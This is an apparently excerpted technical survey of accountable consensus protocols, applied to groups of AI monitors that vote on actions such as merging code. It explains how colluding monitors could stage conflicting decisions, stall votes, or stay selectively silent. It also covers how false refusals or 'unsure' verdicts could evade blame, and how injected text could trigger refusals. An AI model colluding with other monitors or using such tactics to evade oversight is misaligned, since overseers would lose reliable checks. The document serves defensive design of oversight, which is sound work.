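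An operator may prefer to keep its existing protocol and add accountability, for example by having participants attach the signed messages that justify each vote. Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli (2021) prove in *Polygraph* that PBFT-like protocols do not become accountable if participants attach only a limited stretch of recent history. In an earlier announcement, Civit and colleagues reported that participants would need extra logs covering at least on the order of n rounds. In the full paper, they calculate that attaching enough evidence would require on the order of κ²n⁵ bits, where κ is a security parameter that sets the length of signatures.

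Polygraph instead modifies a different protocol, DBFT, so that participants need to attach signed messages from at most the two preceding rounds. Faulty participants can then cause disagreement only by sending different versions of a message that should have been the same for everyone. Participants exchange on the order of κn⁴ bits. In a test on 80 machines across several continents, a blockchain using Polygraph still processed more than 10,000 transactions per second.

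These negative results for PBFT differ from the table, in which PBFT with signatures does as well as almost anything else, because the two papers use different definitions. Polygraph's definition requires every honest participant to obtain the proof from what the protocol itself has delivered. Sheng and colleagues call this narrow, and allow an investigator to question all the participants after the conflict is discovered. The looser definition is probably enough for an operator that can collect logs from all its monitors after an incident, while the stricter one is more useful to companies that do not trust one another to answer questions.

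Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *As easy as ABC*, found a much simpler method that works with any consensus protocol for networks without reliable timing. The monitors run the existing protocol unchanged. When it produces a decision, each monitor sends a signed confirmation to all the others and accepts the decision only after collecting n − t matching confirmations (five in a group of seven).

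If at most two monitors are faulty, the existing protocol gives every honest monitor the same decision, and at least five confirmations arrive. But if two honest monitors accept different decisions, each has five signed confirmations for its decision, and at least three monitors signed confirmations in both sets. An honest monitor confirms only once, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so those three are guilty. Colluders can cause a conflict only by contradicting themselves in the confirmation step, so the investigator does not have to examine locks, reports or old certificates.

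The method identifies at least n − 2t culprits, so choosing a lower t increases the number. If seven monitors are set up to tolerate only one fault, each decision needs six confirmations, and a conflict identifies at least five culprits. But two silent monitors can then block every decision.

In normal operation, ABC adds two rounds in which every monitor messages every other, using on the order of n² bits. To limit communication, monitors first circulate a short certificate with a single threshold signature. If two short certificates conflict, the monitors exchange their full sets of signed confirmations, which takes on the order of n³ messages. Civit and colleagues prove that no accountable protocol of this kind can do better than n³ when t grows in proportion to n. The short certificates would not be enough to convict anyone, because more than t faulty monitors may be able to forge an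 honest monitor's share of a threshold signature. The proof therefore uses only ordinary individual signatures.

ABC needs much less communication than the transformation that Civit and colleagues proposed in *Crime and Punishment*, but that transformation covers a wider range of tasks. ABC is for agreement and a few related problems, such as reliable broadcast. Adding ABC to HotStuff also removes HotStuff's main advantage, which is that its communication in good conditions grows only in proportion to n.

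For very large groups, *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2026) replaces confirmation by everyone with confirmation by a randomly chosen committee, so the added communication grows more slowly than n². An investigator can name a number of guilty monitors equal to about a third of the committee's expected size. The method requires a fixed fraction of the whole group to remain honest, and it assumes that an attacker cannot take over a participant while a message from an honest sender is on its way to that participant. It would not help a group of seven monitors but might help a network of thousands of agents.

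None of these methods can be relied on to expose colluders before they do damage. *Polygraph* (Civit et al.) proves that when more than t participants may be faulty, no protocol can guarantee to identify even one faulty participant by the time an honest participant is about to accept a conflicting decision. One company may therefore have merged the code before the proof against E, F and G exists.

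### Why some guarantees stop at 2t faults

In a group of seven monitors, PBFT and HotStuff-view guarantee that faulty monitors can be identified only if at most four are faulty, while LibraBFT, Polygraph and ABC guarantee this with up to five. No protocol can guarantee it with more than five, because a conflict requires two honest monitors.

The results are compatible because the protocols differ in what an honest monitor must have before it accepts a decision. In PBFT, it needs only a commit certificate. The reports that expose a false lock belong to an earlier stage, and an honest monitor is sure to have them only if the colluders needed an honest vote at that stage. Five colluders can fill a quorum of five by themselves, so they do not need one. In LibraBFT, a monitor must have the whole chain of blocks before it accepts a decision, and in ABC it must have the signed confirmations. Colluders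 in these two protocols therefore have to give an honest monitor the evidence against them to get it to accept a decision.

*Polygraph* offers another explanation, based on who is investigating. Civit and colleagues say that participants can hold one another accountable however many are faulty, but that separate clients cannot do so once two-thirds of the participants are faulty. A coalition that large can rewrite the record, and the client cannot tell honest answers from false ones. Civit and colleagues cite Sheng and colleagues' work as confirmation. But the LibraBFT result also applies to an outside client, even when five of seven participants are faulty, so where the evidence is kept seems to matter more than who asks for it.

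Five colluding monitors can produce a fully signed decision without any honest monitor taking part. An outside client that hears only from the colluders sees one consistent history and has no reason to investigate. To find the conflict, the client has to reach both of the honest monitors that accepted different decisions.

### Forensics in running systems

Sheng and colleagues built their analysis into software for Diem, a Facebook-backed cryptocurrency that used LibraBFT. Each participant stores the certificates it receives in a database. A separate program, which any client can run, regularly requests these certificates, compares them, and displays any conflicting blocks and the culprits' keys.

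To test it, they created misbehaving participants with a method called Twins, which runs two copies of a participant under one identity. In a simple case, two of four participants have twins. The testers split the network so that one side has the two originals and one honest participant, and the other side has the two twins and the other honest participant. Each side has three of the four identities, which is enough for a decision, so the two sides can accept conflicting blocks. To create conflicts across rounds, the testers also dropped selected types of message.

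In the simple test, copies that each follow the rules perfectly can together produce a valid proof of guilt. An operator of AI monitors could cause this by accident, for example by running one monitor on two servers with the same signing key. A monitor that restarts from an old backup may also lose its lock and sign a false report. The proof would correctly show that the monitor broke the protocol, but it would not show collusion. Before treating three such proofs as evidence of collusion, an investigator should check whether the three monitors share a server or a software update.

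Many companies keep shared records with simpler protocols such as Raft and Paxos, which tolerate crashed computers but not dishonest ones. Decisions in these protocols need only a majority, and in a group of seven, two majorities of four may share only one member, so a single dishonest member can cause a conflict. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds signatures and linked fingerprints to the log, so that after a conflict an auditor who collects the members' records can prove that at least one of them is guilty. This works when up to n − 2 of the n members are dishonest. It cannot guarantee more than one name, because there may be only one culprit.

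On four machines with small messages, the modified version of Raft reached 87.8% of the ordinary version's peak throughput and added 44 milliseconds of delay. In a trial with digital currency software over a wide-area network, it reached 97.8% and added 326 milliseconds. These delays would hardly matter to a group of AI monitors if each takes several seconds to read a case. But a group that uses Raft is much easier to subvert, so the addition makes most sense for a company that already depends on Raft and cannot easily replace it.

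*Chasing the Speed of Light* (Berger, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) uses forensics to make a system faster. Its protocol, Mercury, normally runs in a mode that tolerates about half the usual number of faults, or three instead of six with 21 participants around the world. By giving nearby participants more voting weight, it can reach a decision with as few as seven of them. Four to six colluders could then cause a conflict, but regular audits can identify at least four of them, because the forensic guarantee extends to twice the lower threshold. Mercury then expels the culprits and returns to its slower mode. In tests, it finalised transactions in less than 0.4 seconds, half the time of a PBFT-like system on the same network. Participants may have to reverse a decision after an audit, so clients wait for extra matching replies before they treat a result as final.

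## When no record can identify the colluders

Some failures leave no contradictory signatures. After a conflict in Algorand, for example, an investigator can collect every message that the honest monitors received and still be unable to prove that any particular monitor was at fault. Sheng and colleagues proved this for particular protocols, along with a limit that applies to every protocol, whatever its monitors sign.

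These proofs all describe two possible histories in which different monitors are guilty but the investigator gets the same record. The investigator has only the record to go on, so the verdict must be the same in both. A monitor that is honest in either history therefore can't be convicted, and if every monitor is honest in at least one of them, none can be.

*Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for safe accusations. A participant may accuse another only if the accused is faulty in every history consistent with what the accuser has seen and with the protocol's assumed limit on the number of faulty participants. After a failure, the investigator knows that this limit may have been exceeded and must also consider histories with more colluders, so fewer accusations are safe.

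Civit and colleagues use the same method to show that, on a network without reliable timing, every irrevocable accusation needs a commission fault. If A accuses G without one, a second history is possible in which G followed all the rules and any missing messages are merely late. A would see the same thing in that history and wrongly accuse G.

### Four histories of seven monitors

The general limit is easiest to see in a group that tolerates as many faults as possible. If every message arrives on time, t can be anything below n/2, so seven monitors can tolerate three faults instead of two. Consider four things that could happen to such a group:

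1. E, F and G have crashed. A, B, C and D are honest, and the only valid proposal they have received is "merge". The group tolerates three faults, so these four must be able to decide by themselves, and they accept "merge".
2. A, B and C have crashed. D, E, F and G are honest, and the only valid proposal they have received is "hold". They accept "hold".
3. D, E, F and G collude against A, B and C. D runs two copies of itself. One copy deals with A, B and C exactly as D did in the first history, while E, F and G send them nothing. A, B and C cannot distinguish this from a crash, so they accept "merge". Meanwhile D's other copy joins E, F and G in acting out the second history, ignoring everything that A, B and C send.
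4. A, B, C and D collude against E, F and G. D again runs two copies. One of them deals with E, F and G as in the second history, so they accept "hold". The other joins A, B and C in acting out the first.

Whichever coalition is guilty, the investigator receives the same two sets of messages, one leading to "merge" and the other to "hold". A, B and C may be the victims, and so may E, F and G, so the investigator cannot convict any of these six. Only D took part on both sides, and it colluded in either case. Even with the records of all seven monitors, the investigator can convict only one of the four colluders.

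The proof for any n works the same way. Divide the monitors into groups P and Q, with t members each, and R, with the remaining n − 2t. Because the protocol tolerates t silent members, P and R must be able to decide without Q, and Q and R must be able to decide without P. If Q and R collude, they can deal with P as though Q had crashed and also make a separate decision without P. P and R can do the same to Q. Either coalition has n − t members, and both produce the same record. A protocol that guaranteed to name more than n − 2t colluders would have to name a monitor outside R, and that monitor would be honest in one of the two cases. So when n − t monitors may be faulty, no protocol with t < n/2 can guarantee to name more than n − 2t colluders.

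This theorem and its proof do not quite match. Sheng and colleagues state the theorem for cases where two honest monitors accept conflicting decisions, but in the last two histories the honest monitors all agree, and their decision conflicts only with the one that the colluders staged. The staged decision can still mislead clients who trust any decision that four monitors report. One client can hear "merge" from A, B, C and D while another hears "hold" from D, E, F and G. *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2021) avoids the mismatch by defining a safety violation in terms of the evidence that clients receive.

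### The price of tolerating more faults

Each additional fault that a group tolerates costs two names. With seven monitors, the most that a protocol can guarantee is five names at t = 1, three at t = 2 and one at t = 3. For a group of 100 the limits are:

| Faults tolerated (t) | Most names a protocol can guarantee (n − 2t) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80 |
| 25 | 50 |
| 33 | 34 |
| 40 | 20 |
| 49 | 2 |

*From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025) calls accountability and consistency "inherently at odds". It adds that a protocol would ideally identify a larger share of the participants than the share it tolerates. By the formula above, this requires n − 2t > t, so t must be less than a third of n. If t is more than a third of n, the group tolerates more colluders but cannot guarantee that it will identify even t of them.

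Neu and colleagues point out that the theorem describes a trade-off between accountability and liveness. The group loses accountability by tolerating silent members, since each of the first two histories requires it to reach a decision while t members send nothing. Requiring six signatures, as in the ABC example, rules out both histories because four monitors can no longer decide by themselves, but it also lets two silent monitors block the group.

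The limit can't be lowered for protocols in general, because some protocols reach it. Neu and colleagues give the example of HotStuff with quorums of n − t, which can convict the n − 2t members that two quorums must share. An operator who can hold an action for an hour with little harm therefore seems better off with a low t, since a stalled group can wait for somebody to restart a monitor. A group that has to keep working through outages needs a higher t and can convict fewer members after a failure.

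At the extreme, a group might count only the monitors that are online and keep making decisions however few there are. Neu and colleagues prove that such a group cannot guarantee that it will identify any colluders. Suppose half the monitors collude, cut off contact with the honest half and build a separate record. Each half can claim that the other was offline, and an outsider cannot tell which half is lying.

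Their remedy is to keep two records. One keeps growing while members are offline and is reliable as long as fewer than half of the online members are faulty. The other contains only decisions that more than two-thirds of all members have confirmed, and a conflict in it identifies at least a third of all members as faulty. Clients choose which record to rely on. Neu and colleagues suggest that a coffee shop might accept a payment that could later be reversed, while a car dealer would prefer to wait for the second record. An operator of AI monitors could likewise use the first record for actions that are easy to undo.

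### Three ways to lose the evidence

With seven monitors and t = 2, the general limit still allows three colluders to be identified, and PBFT with signatures achieves this when three or four monitors are faulty. Other protocols identify fewer because of details that do not affect their safety when at most two monitors are faulty.

PBFT provides no evidence of who colluded if the monitors authenticate votes with shared-key codes, because the receiver of a vote can forge it. Suppose that A, B and G say they accepted "merge" on the votes of A, B, E, F and G. C, E and F say they accepted "hold" on the votes of C, D, E, F and G, and D received too few votes to accept anything. A, B and G may have colluded and forged the "merge" votes of E and F. Alternatively, C, E and F may have colluded, with E and F voting both ways and all three forging G's "hold" vote. Both explanations require three colluders,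 and every monitor is innocent in at least one of them. Signatures would have prevented both forgeries.

Algorand does use signatures, but it has a rule that tells participants to change their vote when too few messages arrive. Its committees are normally random, though Sheng and colleagues say that their argument also works without them. So suppose the same seven monitors vote at every step and five votes are enough:

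1. All seven favour "merge". For two steps, E, F and G send their votes to A but not to B, C or D.
2. A counts seven votes and accepts "merge".
3. B, C and D count at most four votes, so the rule makes them switch to a default outcome, such as leaving the code unchanged. E, F and G claim that they never received votes from B, C and D, and they switch too.
4. The six monitors other than A now vote for the default, and they accept it.

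Here honest monitors disagree, since A has accepted "merge" while B, C and D have accepted the default. Yet the investigator would have the same record if B, C and D had withheld their votes from E, F and G and then lied about what they received. A is honest in both cases, B, C and D only in the first, and E, F and G only in the second, so the investigator can't convict anyone. Algorand assumes that messages arrive on time, but this doesn't help an outsider decide who is lying about a missing vote.

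Random committees also make colluders harder to identify, because if a participant rarely serves twice, there are seldom two messages from it to compare. In *Player-Replaceability and Forensic Support are Two Sides of the Same (Crypto) Coin*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues first tried adding random committees to HotStuff and found that this removed its forensic support, because a faulty member could vote against an earlier decision and pass for an honest member that had not yet heard of it.

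They solved this with what they call transition certificates. Before entering a new round, a participant must collect messages from two-thirds of the previous round's committee. This keeps honest participants up to date, so no one can use being out of date as an excuse. If fewer than about two-thirds of all participants are faulty, a conflict exposes at least as many culprits as a third of the expected committee size. So attribution is still possible with random committees if the protocol makes members prove what they knew when they voted.

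HotStuff-null loses evidence because its votes include no reference to what prompted them. In the earlier example, only G could be named, because E and F might have received a certificate that gave them a legitimate reason to switch. If they are honest, they can show the investigator that certificate, but the investigator may have heard only from A, B, C and D. Waiting for E and F does not solve this, because guilty monitors might never reply. Convicting them without a reply might convict honest monitors whose messages are late.

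Civit and colleagues show that such links may have to extend back through several messages. Suppose that B may vote only after a message from A, and C may vote only after B has voted. D receives C's vote. Unless C attaches B's vote, D cannot tell whether C waited for it or voted too early. If D also needs to check B, then B must put A's message and its own vote under a single signature. Otherwise C could remove A's message and make B look guilty. These attachments can grow into a long chain, whereas HotStuff-view adds only a round number to each vote.

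### What the proofs assume

These results depend on four assumptions, and an operator may be able to avoid some of them.

One assumption is that no trustworthy party records the messages between monitors. In the example with t = 3, such a party could tell the two coalitions apart. If D, E, F and G are colluding, A, B and C keep sending messages to E, F and G and get no reply. If A, B, C and D are colluding, E, F and G keep sending messages to A, B and C and get no reply. Civit and colleagues imagine a more powerful relay that also checks each message against everything the sender has sent and received, and permanently ignores any sender that breaks the rules. The worst colluders could then do to the protocol is stop sending messages. Civit and colleagues call this relay unrealistic, but a company's own gateway could do much of what it does.

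Even a recorder that stores very little can weaken the trade-off. In *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security*, Tas, Tse and colleagues (2022) say that a blockchain able to prove a third of its participants guilty normally cannot keep making decisions once more than a third are faulty, even if messages arrive on time. In their system, Babylon, participants post signed fingerprints of their decisions to Bitcoin, and the system uses Bitcoin to order decisions when the participants stall. If Bitcoin is secure, Babylon keeps working with almost half the participants faulty, and a conflict still exposes a third of all participants. The n − 2t limit would allow hardly any participants to be identified at that level of tolerance.

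Bitcoin also establishes which of two conflicting histories came first. Without such a record, an attacker could buy the signing keys of participants that had left and use them to sign a false history. The same could happen with the keys of retired AI monitors. However, a large coalition can still post the fingerprint of a decision and withhold the decision itself until much later. Babylon's clients therefore stop accepting new decisions when they see a properly signed fingerprint without a matching decision. Tas and colleagues prove that once half the participants are faulty, no system that posts only part of its data can guarantee progress.

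The proofs also leave out evidence from outside the protocol. Sheng and colleagues note that hardware, software and network forensics might still help when the messages prove nothing. In the Algorand example, a hosting company's traffic logs might show that E's server sent nothing to B's during the two disputed steps. This could settle which side withheld its votes, but only for people who trust the hosting company and believe nobody altered the logs.

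These proofs allow colluders to behave in any way, so they must allow for E, F and G all keeping to the same story. Colluders that pursue their own interests might break from it. Redbelly Network's *what is blockchain accountability and why it matters* describes TRAP, a protocol published in 2022 that rewards participants for pretending to join a coalition and then exposing it. If F handed over a signed message in which E agreed to ignore A, B and C, the investigator would have proof that the ordinary record lacks. TRAP only works if participants want the reward. A company running a monitor might want it, but it is much less clear what would persuade a model that colludes because of its training.

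The proofs assume that an operator must be certain who colluded. An operator could act on probability instead, but if two coalitions are equally likely to leave the same record, reading it does not change the odds between them. The operator needs some other reason to suspect one coalition, such as poor results on earlier tests.

Lowering the standard of proof can also lead to many false accusations against honest participants. Cheng and colleagues tested accusations of silence on a network that lost 2% of messages. When t + 1 accusers were enough to condemn a participant, 91.2% of the honest participants were falsely accused. Requiring a majority of accusers reduced this to 0.002%.

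## Assigning blame for missing verdicts

When E, F and G stall the group of seven by sending nothing, the four honest monitors have only the missing messages as evidence.

Suppose monitor A complains that it has no vote from monitor G. G may have withheld the vote, the network may have lost it, or A may have received it and be lying. Cheng and colleagues prove that even when every message arrives on time, the other monitors cannot tell whether G withheld the vote or A is lying, because they cannot observe the link between A and G. A's complaint therefore doesn't prove that G is at fault. In a group that tolerates two faults, a second complaint does not help, since both complainants could be faulty. If the network is working, three complaints could all be false only if three monitors were lying, which is more than the group tolerates. But after a stall, the investigator has good reason to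 think that more than two monitors are faulty, so all three complainants could be lying.

Treating a missing verdict as a failure also requires a deadline. The usual definition of liveness requires only that a decision arrive eventually, so no one can ever show that it has been violated. In *Accountable Liveness*, Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues set a deadline and count a violation when more than t honest monitors still lack a decision after it passes.

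### How often the network may fail

Under partial synchrony, network delay could be the reason for any missing message. Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues therefore limit how often the network can fail. They divide time into periods of equal length and call a period synchronous if every message in it arrives within a known delay, Δ. In any sufficiently long window, the share of periods that are asynchronous can be at most x. If x is 1/5 and the window has 100 periods, at most 20 are asynchronous, although nobody knows which. Setting x to 0 gives a synchronous network, and setting it to 1 gives partial synchrony.

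This model is called x-partial synchrony. The main result is that protocols that keep the standard guarantees under partial synchrony can be designed to also assign blame for a stall if and only if x < 1/2 and f < n/2. Such protocols do not stall for long on a working network when fewer than a third of the monitors are faulty, so the result matters when between a third and a half are faulty.

The assumption about x is a judgement about real networks. Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues suggest a Δ of seconds, periods of tens of seconds, a window of tens of hours and an x of tens of percentage points. They argue that internet outages lasting more than a few hours are very rare. An operator could instead treat the whole window as the maximum delay and run a protocol for synchronous networks. Some of these protocols keep working even if almost every member is faulty. But decisions could then take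 tens of hours, and the group could reach conflicting decisions if a message took longer than the window to arrive.

### From missing votes to names

The method extends Tendermint. Suppose there are 90 monitors, fewer than 45 of them are faulty, and the network is reliable more than half the time. After a stall, the simplest version has four steps:

1. In each round, every monitor blames any other monitor that owed a vote and did not deliver it in time.
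2. Consecutive rounds form a batch, long enough that it very probably includes an honest leader. Each batch gets a list of the monitors that a majority blamed.
3. A batch stays in the analysis only if its list has at least 30 names and shares at least 15 names with the lists of at least half the batches.
4. The method names every monitor that is on the lists of more than half the remaining batches.

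The first step depends on timing. Honest monitors forward everything they receive, so in a reliable round, anything A has received reaches everyone else within Δ, and if A still lacks a message, no honest monitor can have had it for more than Δ. A can then work out which votes G should have sent and whether G had an excuse for not sending them, such as a lock on an earlier decision. To leave time for these inferences, the protocol waits 2Δ or 3Δ between steps, and a round lasts 12Δ.

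In a reliable round, honest monitors never blame one another. A decision needs votes from more than two-thirds of the 90 monitors, so if the leader is also honest and the group still fails to decide, at least 30 monitors must have withheld their votes. Every honest monitor blames the ones that did.

The method uses batches because a faulty leader can spoil a round by proposing nothing, in which case no other monitor has to vote. Leaders are chosen at random and fewer than half the monitors are faulty, so the chance that ten leaders in a row are faulty is less than one in 1,000.

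Without the third step, the method would never name an honest monitor, but it might not name anyone. Suppose 51 of 100 batches are reliable and each of those 51 lists 30 of 44 colluders. The colluders can take turns being silent so that none of them is on more than 35 of these lists. If the 49 unreliable batches list only honest monitors that the network had cut off, no colluder will be on a majority of the 100 lists.

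The third step removes batches like those 49 but never removes a reliable one. Reliable batches list only colluders, and any two lists of 30 drawn from 44 colluders share at least 16 names. Each reliable batch therefore overlaps enough with every other reliable batch, and reliable batches make up more than half of the total. Since the third step discards only unreliable batches, the reliable ones are still a majority of those that remain. An honest monitor can appear only on the lists of unreliable batches, so it is never on more than half of the remaining lists. The method is therefore sound, meaning that it never names an honest monitor.

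It is also complete, meaning that it always names somebody after a stall. An unreliable batch remains after the third step only if it shares 15 names with at least half the batches. At least one of those batches must be reliable, so the 15 shared names all belong to colluders. If 100 batches remain, at least 51 of them list 30 or more colluders each, and the others list at least 15 each. That makes at least 2,265 entries for at most 44 colluders, an average of more than 51 entries per colluder, so at least one colluder must be on more than half the lists.

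Every monitor runs this calculation on shared signed records, and accusations from a majority form the certificate of guilt. Colluders can submit false records, but these cannot remove any name that the method guarantees or add an honest monitor's. The certificate may take up to two more windows after the deadline, or 40 hours if a window is 20 hours, so the method is more useful for deciding which monitors to remove than for rescuing an urgent case.

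Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi note two drawbacks. Rounds run at the pace of the assumed maximum delay, even when the network is faster, and monitors have to broadcast their records continuously. They also suggest building the method into a working system and testing it, since so far only proofs support it.

### How many colluders the method names

An operator that can assume a lower x can name more colluders. Let b be the largest number of faulty monitors the guarantee is meant to cover. The full version of the method keeps a batch if its list has at least n/3 names and has at least 2n/3 − b names in common with each of the lists from more than a share x of the batches. It then names every monitor that appears on more than a share x of the remaining lists. It still does not name honest monitors, because unreliable batches make up at most that share.

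Suppose n = 90, b = 40 and x = 1/5, and 100 batches remain, 80 of them reliable. The reliable batches list at least 30 colluders each and the other 20 list at least 20 each, which makes at least 2,800 entries. A colluder escapes if it is on no more than 20 lists, and the others can be on at most 100. If k of the 40 colluders escape, then

20k + 100(40 − k) ≥ 2,800,

so k is at most 15, and the method names at least 25. In general, it names at least

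b − ⌊(1 + x)(b − n/3) / (1 − x)⌋

monitors, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. This ignores a small correction for batches without an honest leader. The next table compares the result with the most that any method could guarantee for protocols like PBFT.

| Largest unreliable share (x) | Names guaranteed (n = 90, b = 40) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1/5 | 25 | 27 |
| 1/4 | 24 | 25 |
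| 1/3 | 20 | 20 |
| 2/5 | 17 | 20 |

These figures hold whenever 40 or fewer colluders cause a stall. The method does better when there are fewer colluders. With exactly 30 and x = 1/3, it identifies at least 25 of them.

Even on a perfect network, no method can guarantee identifying more than 30 of the 40 colluders, because 30 can stall the group by staying silent while the other ten behave exactly like honest monitors.

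For x = 1/3, the upper bound comes from colluders taking turns being silent. Suppose 20 monitors are silent throughout the window, and three teams of ten are each silent for a different third of it. At any moment 30 monitors are silent, and the remaining 60 are one short of the 61 votes needed for a verdict. Any one of the three teams could be honest, if the network cut it off during its third of the window and the other two teams only pretended to be cut off. Each of these explanations involves 40 colluders and a network that fails a third of the time, so all three are allowed. An investigator can therefore safely name at most the 20 monitors that were always silent.

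Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues prove the upper bound for PBFT, Tendermint, HotStuff and similar protocols, which make no decision if a third of the members drop out of each round. They conjecture that it holds for all protocols, but their proof doesn't cover every design because some other protocol might reach a decision in the brief exchanges when one team falls silent and another returns. They doubt that this would reliably prevent a stall.

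### Why blame is impossible at one half

The limit on f exists because colluding monitors can produce the same evidence as honest monitors whose peers have crashed. Take six monitors and suppose A, B and C crash. The protocol can't let the other three decide alone, because if any three could, a network failure might lead the two halves to opposite decisions even if no monitor is faulty. The group therefore stalls, and if the protocol guarantees blame, D, E and F must be able to produce a certificate against one of the three that crashed, say A. But if D, E and F are the colluders, they can ignore everything from A, B and C, act as though those three had crashed, and produce the same certificate against an honest A.

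In 2022, Tas and colleagues had given a preliminary definition of accountable liveness and proved a similar limit. If half or more of the participants are faulty, a protocol that can convict colluders after a safety violation cannot also guarantee that it will convict them after a stall, even if all messages arrive on time. Using Bitcoin as an outside record does not help unless the participants post about half of their data to it.

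The limit on x has a similar proof. In the group of seven, suppose nobody hears from E, F and G in the first half of the window, and nobody hears from A, B and C in the second half. Only four monitors are in contact at any time, so they never collect five votes. E, F and G may have colluded to fake the first outage, with the second being real. Or the first may have been real, and A, B and C colluded to fake the second. D receives the same messages in both cases. Each explanation requires the network to fail for half the window, so once x reaches 1/2 both are possible, and a certificate against either side might convict honest monitors. Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues extend this argument to every protocol that tolerates as many faults as possible under partial synchrony.

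A group can also respond to silence without proving who is at fault. Ethereum, a large blockchain, uses an inactivity leak, in which participants that do not vote gradually lose voting weight until the active ones hold more than two-thirds of what remains. If 40 of 90 equally weighted monitors went silent, the other 50 could reach decisions again once the silent ones had lost a little over 37.5% of their weight. The leak treats an honest participant that has lost its connection the same as a saboteur. If the network split the monitors into groups of 50 and 40 for long enough, each side would reduce the other's weight until both could decide alone, which could be dangerous. Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues describe the leak as a heuristic without a formal specification. Tas and colleagues describe an attack on it that works by withholding data.

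### Silence towards only some monitors

Colluders can also send nothing to a few monitors and behave normally towards the rest. Cheng and colleagues call this selective silence, and point out that *Accountable Liveness* does not identify those responsible. Honest monitors forward the missing votes to one another, which can prevent the stall, but the colluders remain in the group and can try again.

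The Vigil protocol makes each monitor sign a list of the votes it received. A link between two monitors counts only if each confirms a vote from the other, and a monitor that claims to hold a vote may have to produce it. Honest monitors then accuse any monitor with too few links. No protocol can reliably catch a monitor that is silent towards t or fewer honest ones, because those few might be lying. The best a protocol can do is catch a monitor that is silent towards at least t + 1 honest ones, which is three in a group of seven, where t is 2.

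In a test on servers in Beijing and Shanghai, 12 of 31 participants were faulty, and Vigil was set to allow silence towards up to 15 honest participants. It convicted nobody when the faulty participants ignored 15 honest ones, and all 12 when they ignored 16. A comparison system that forwarded every vote, as *Accountable Liveness* does, made accusations only when the faulty participants ignored all 19 honest ones. Colluders who stay within Vigil's limit can continue indefinitely, but they only cause extra traffic, because honest participants supply the missing messages.

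Another test shows why an operator should not set x too low. Cheng and colleagues added a server in Tokyo, whose links lost 5.8% of messages, and Vigil's filter classed five of 50 rounds as unreliable. Vigil convicted ten honest participants when a single round of accusations was enough, and none when it required accusations in more than 16% of the rounds. Raising the requirement also let colluders escape, and at 49% Vigil convicted none of the 15 colluders.

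Some protocols can identify one faulty participant from the decision itself. In *Prefix Consensus For Censorship Resistant BFT* (2026), participants make proposals in a publicly ranked order, and faulty ones can cut the agreed list short. The first proposer missing from a shortened list is then identified as faulty, without extra messages. This rule is sound only if honest participants received one another's proposals consistently, so it too depends on the network.

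### Timeouts, refusals and "unsure"

Applying these results to AI monitors extends the theory and still needs testing. The proofs assume that an honest participant replies as soon as the protocol requires, but an honest AI monitor may need a minute to read a long case, and it may return something other than a verdict.

A timeout is the closest match to a missing vote. The deadline has to allow for both network delay and the slowest honest model, which can make the method very slow. If the operator sets Δ to one minute to cover both, a round takes 12 minutes, a batch of ten rounds takes two hours, and 100 batches take more than eight days. A long queue can also cause a false alarm. In *Accountable Liveness*, monitors signal progress at the end of each round only if every item pending at its start has been decided. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi point out that a persistent backlog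 would therefore look like a stall, and suggest that monitors withhold the signal only when an item has passed its own deadline.

If the operator treats outages at model suppliers as network failures, an outage at any one supplier makes the period unreliable for the whole group. Four suppliers that are each down 5% of the time, at different times, would give an x of 1/5. If the operator instead treats an unavailable monitor as faulty, the method may correctly name one whose usage quota ran out. The certificate would show that the monitor failed to vote when it should have, but not that it colluded.

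Refusals are harder to classify. A monitor might sign a message declining to judge a case because the code resembles malware. It has replied on time, so whether it broke a rule depends on how the rules treat refusals. If they allow refusals, three colluders in a group of seven can refuse every case and stall the group without giving anyone grounds for blame. If they count a refusal as a missing vote, honest monitors with cautious safety training will be blamed even when the network is working perfectly. The soundness proof would then fail, because it relies on honest monitors never blaming one another in a reliable round. An attacker could exploit this by adding text to a proposed action to make one supplier's models refuse.

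An "unsure" verdict raises the same problem, but the operator can avoid the stall by counting both "unsure" and refusals as votes for "hold". Every timely reply then counts towards a decision, and the operator blames only monitors that stay silent. Colluders could still give a false verdict by answering "unsure" to cases they understand. An honest monitor in doubt could send the same reply, so the operator would need other evidence, such as how often the monitor is unsure about test cases with known answers.

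## Locating bad monitors from the tests they run on one another

An operator can collect evidence about its monitors before a failure occurs by having them test one another. Monitor A can give monitor B a case for which A has the answer, or review B's past verdicts, and then report B as honest or faulty. When many monitors do this, some of the reports come from faulty monitors. Computer engineers faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they wanted large machines to find their own broken parts but could test each part only with another part that might also be broken.

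### The Preparata–Metze–Chien model

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, described such a machine as n units that test one another. An honest tester always reports correctly on the unit it tests, while a faulty tester may report anything. Preparata and colleagues proved that a single round of tests can be sure to name every faulty unit, when there are up to t of them, only if the system meets two conditions:

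- n is at least 2t + 1.
- Each unit has at least t testers.

The second condition is needed because a unit with fewer than t testers might have only faulty ones. Their reports would then be worthless, and the unit itself could be either honest or faulty without the number of faulty units exceeding t.

Hakimi and Amin proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (1974) that these two conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other. With seven monitors and t = 3, for example, the operator can arrange the monitors in a circle and have each one test the next three, for a total of 21 tests. If honest testers never make mistakes, the operator could use the results to identify E, F and G, the three colluders that could make a group of seven accept conflicting decisions.

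If two monitors do test each other, having t testers for each monitor may not be enough. Suppose t = 2, A and E test D, and A and D test E. If A is faulty, and D and E accuse each other, the operator cannot tell whether D or E is lying. Hakimi and Amin added a third condition to cover such cases. In the form that *(t, k)-Diagnosable System* (Araki and Shibata, 2003) uses for a wider class of systems, the condition is that any group of 2(t − p) monitors must have more than p testers outside the group, for every p from 0 to t − 1. The example fails this condition because, with t = 2 and p = 1, any pair needs at least two outside testers, and D and E have only A.

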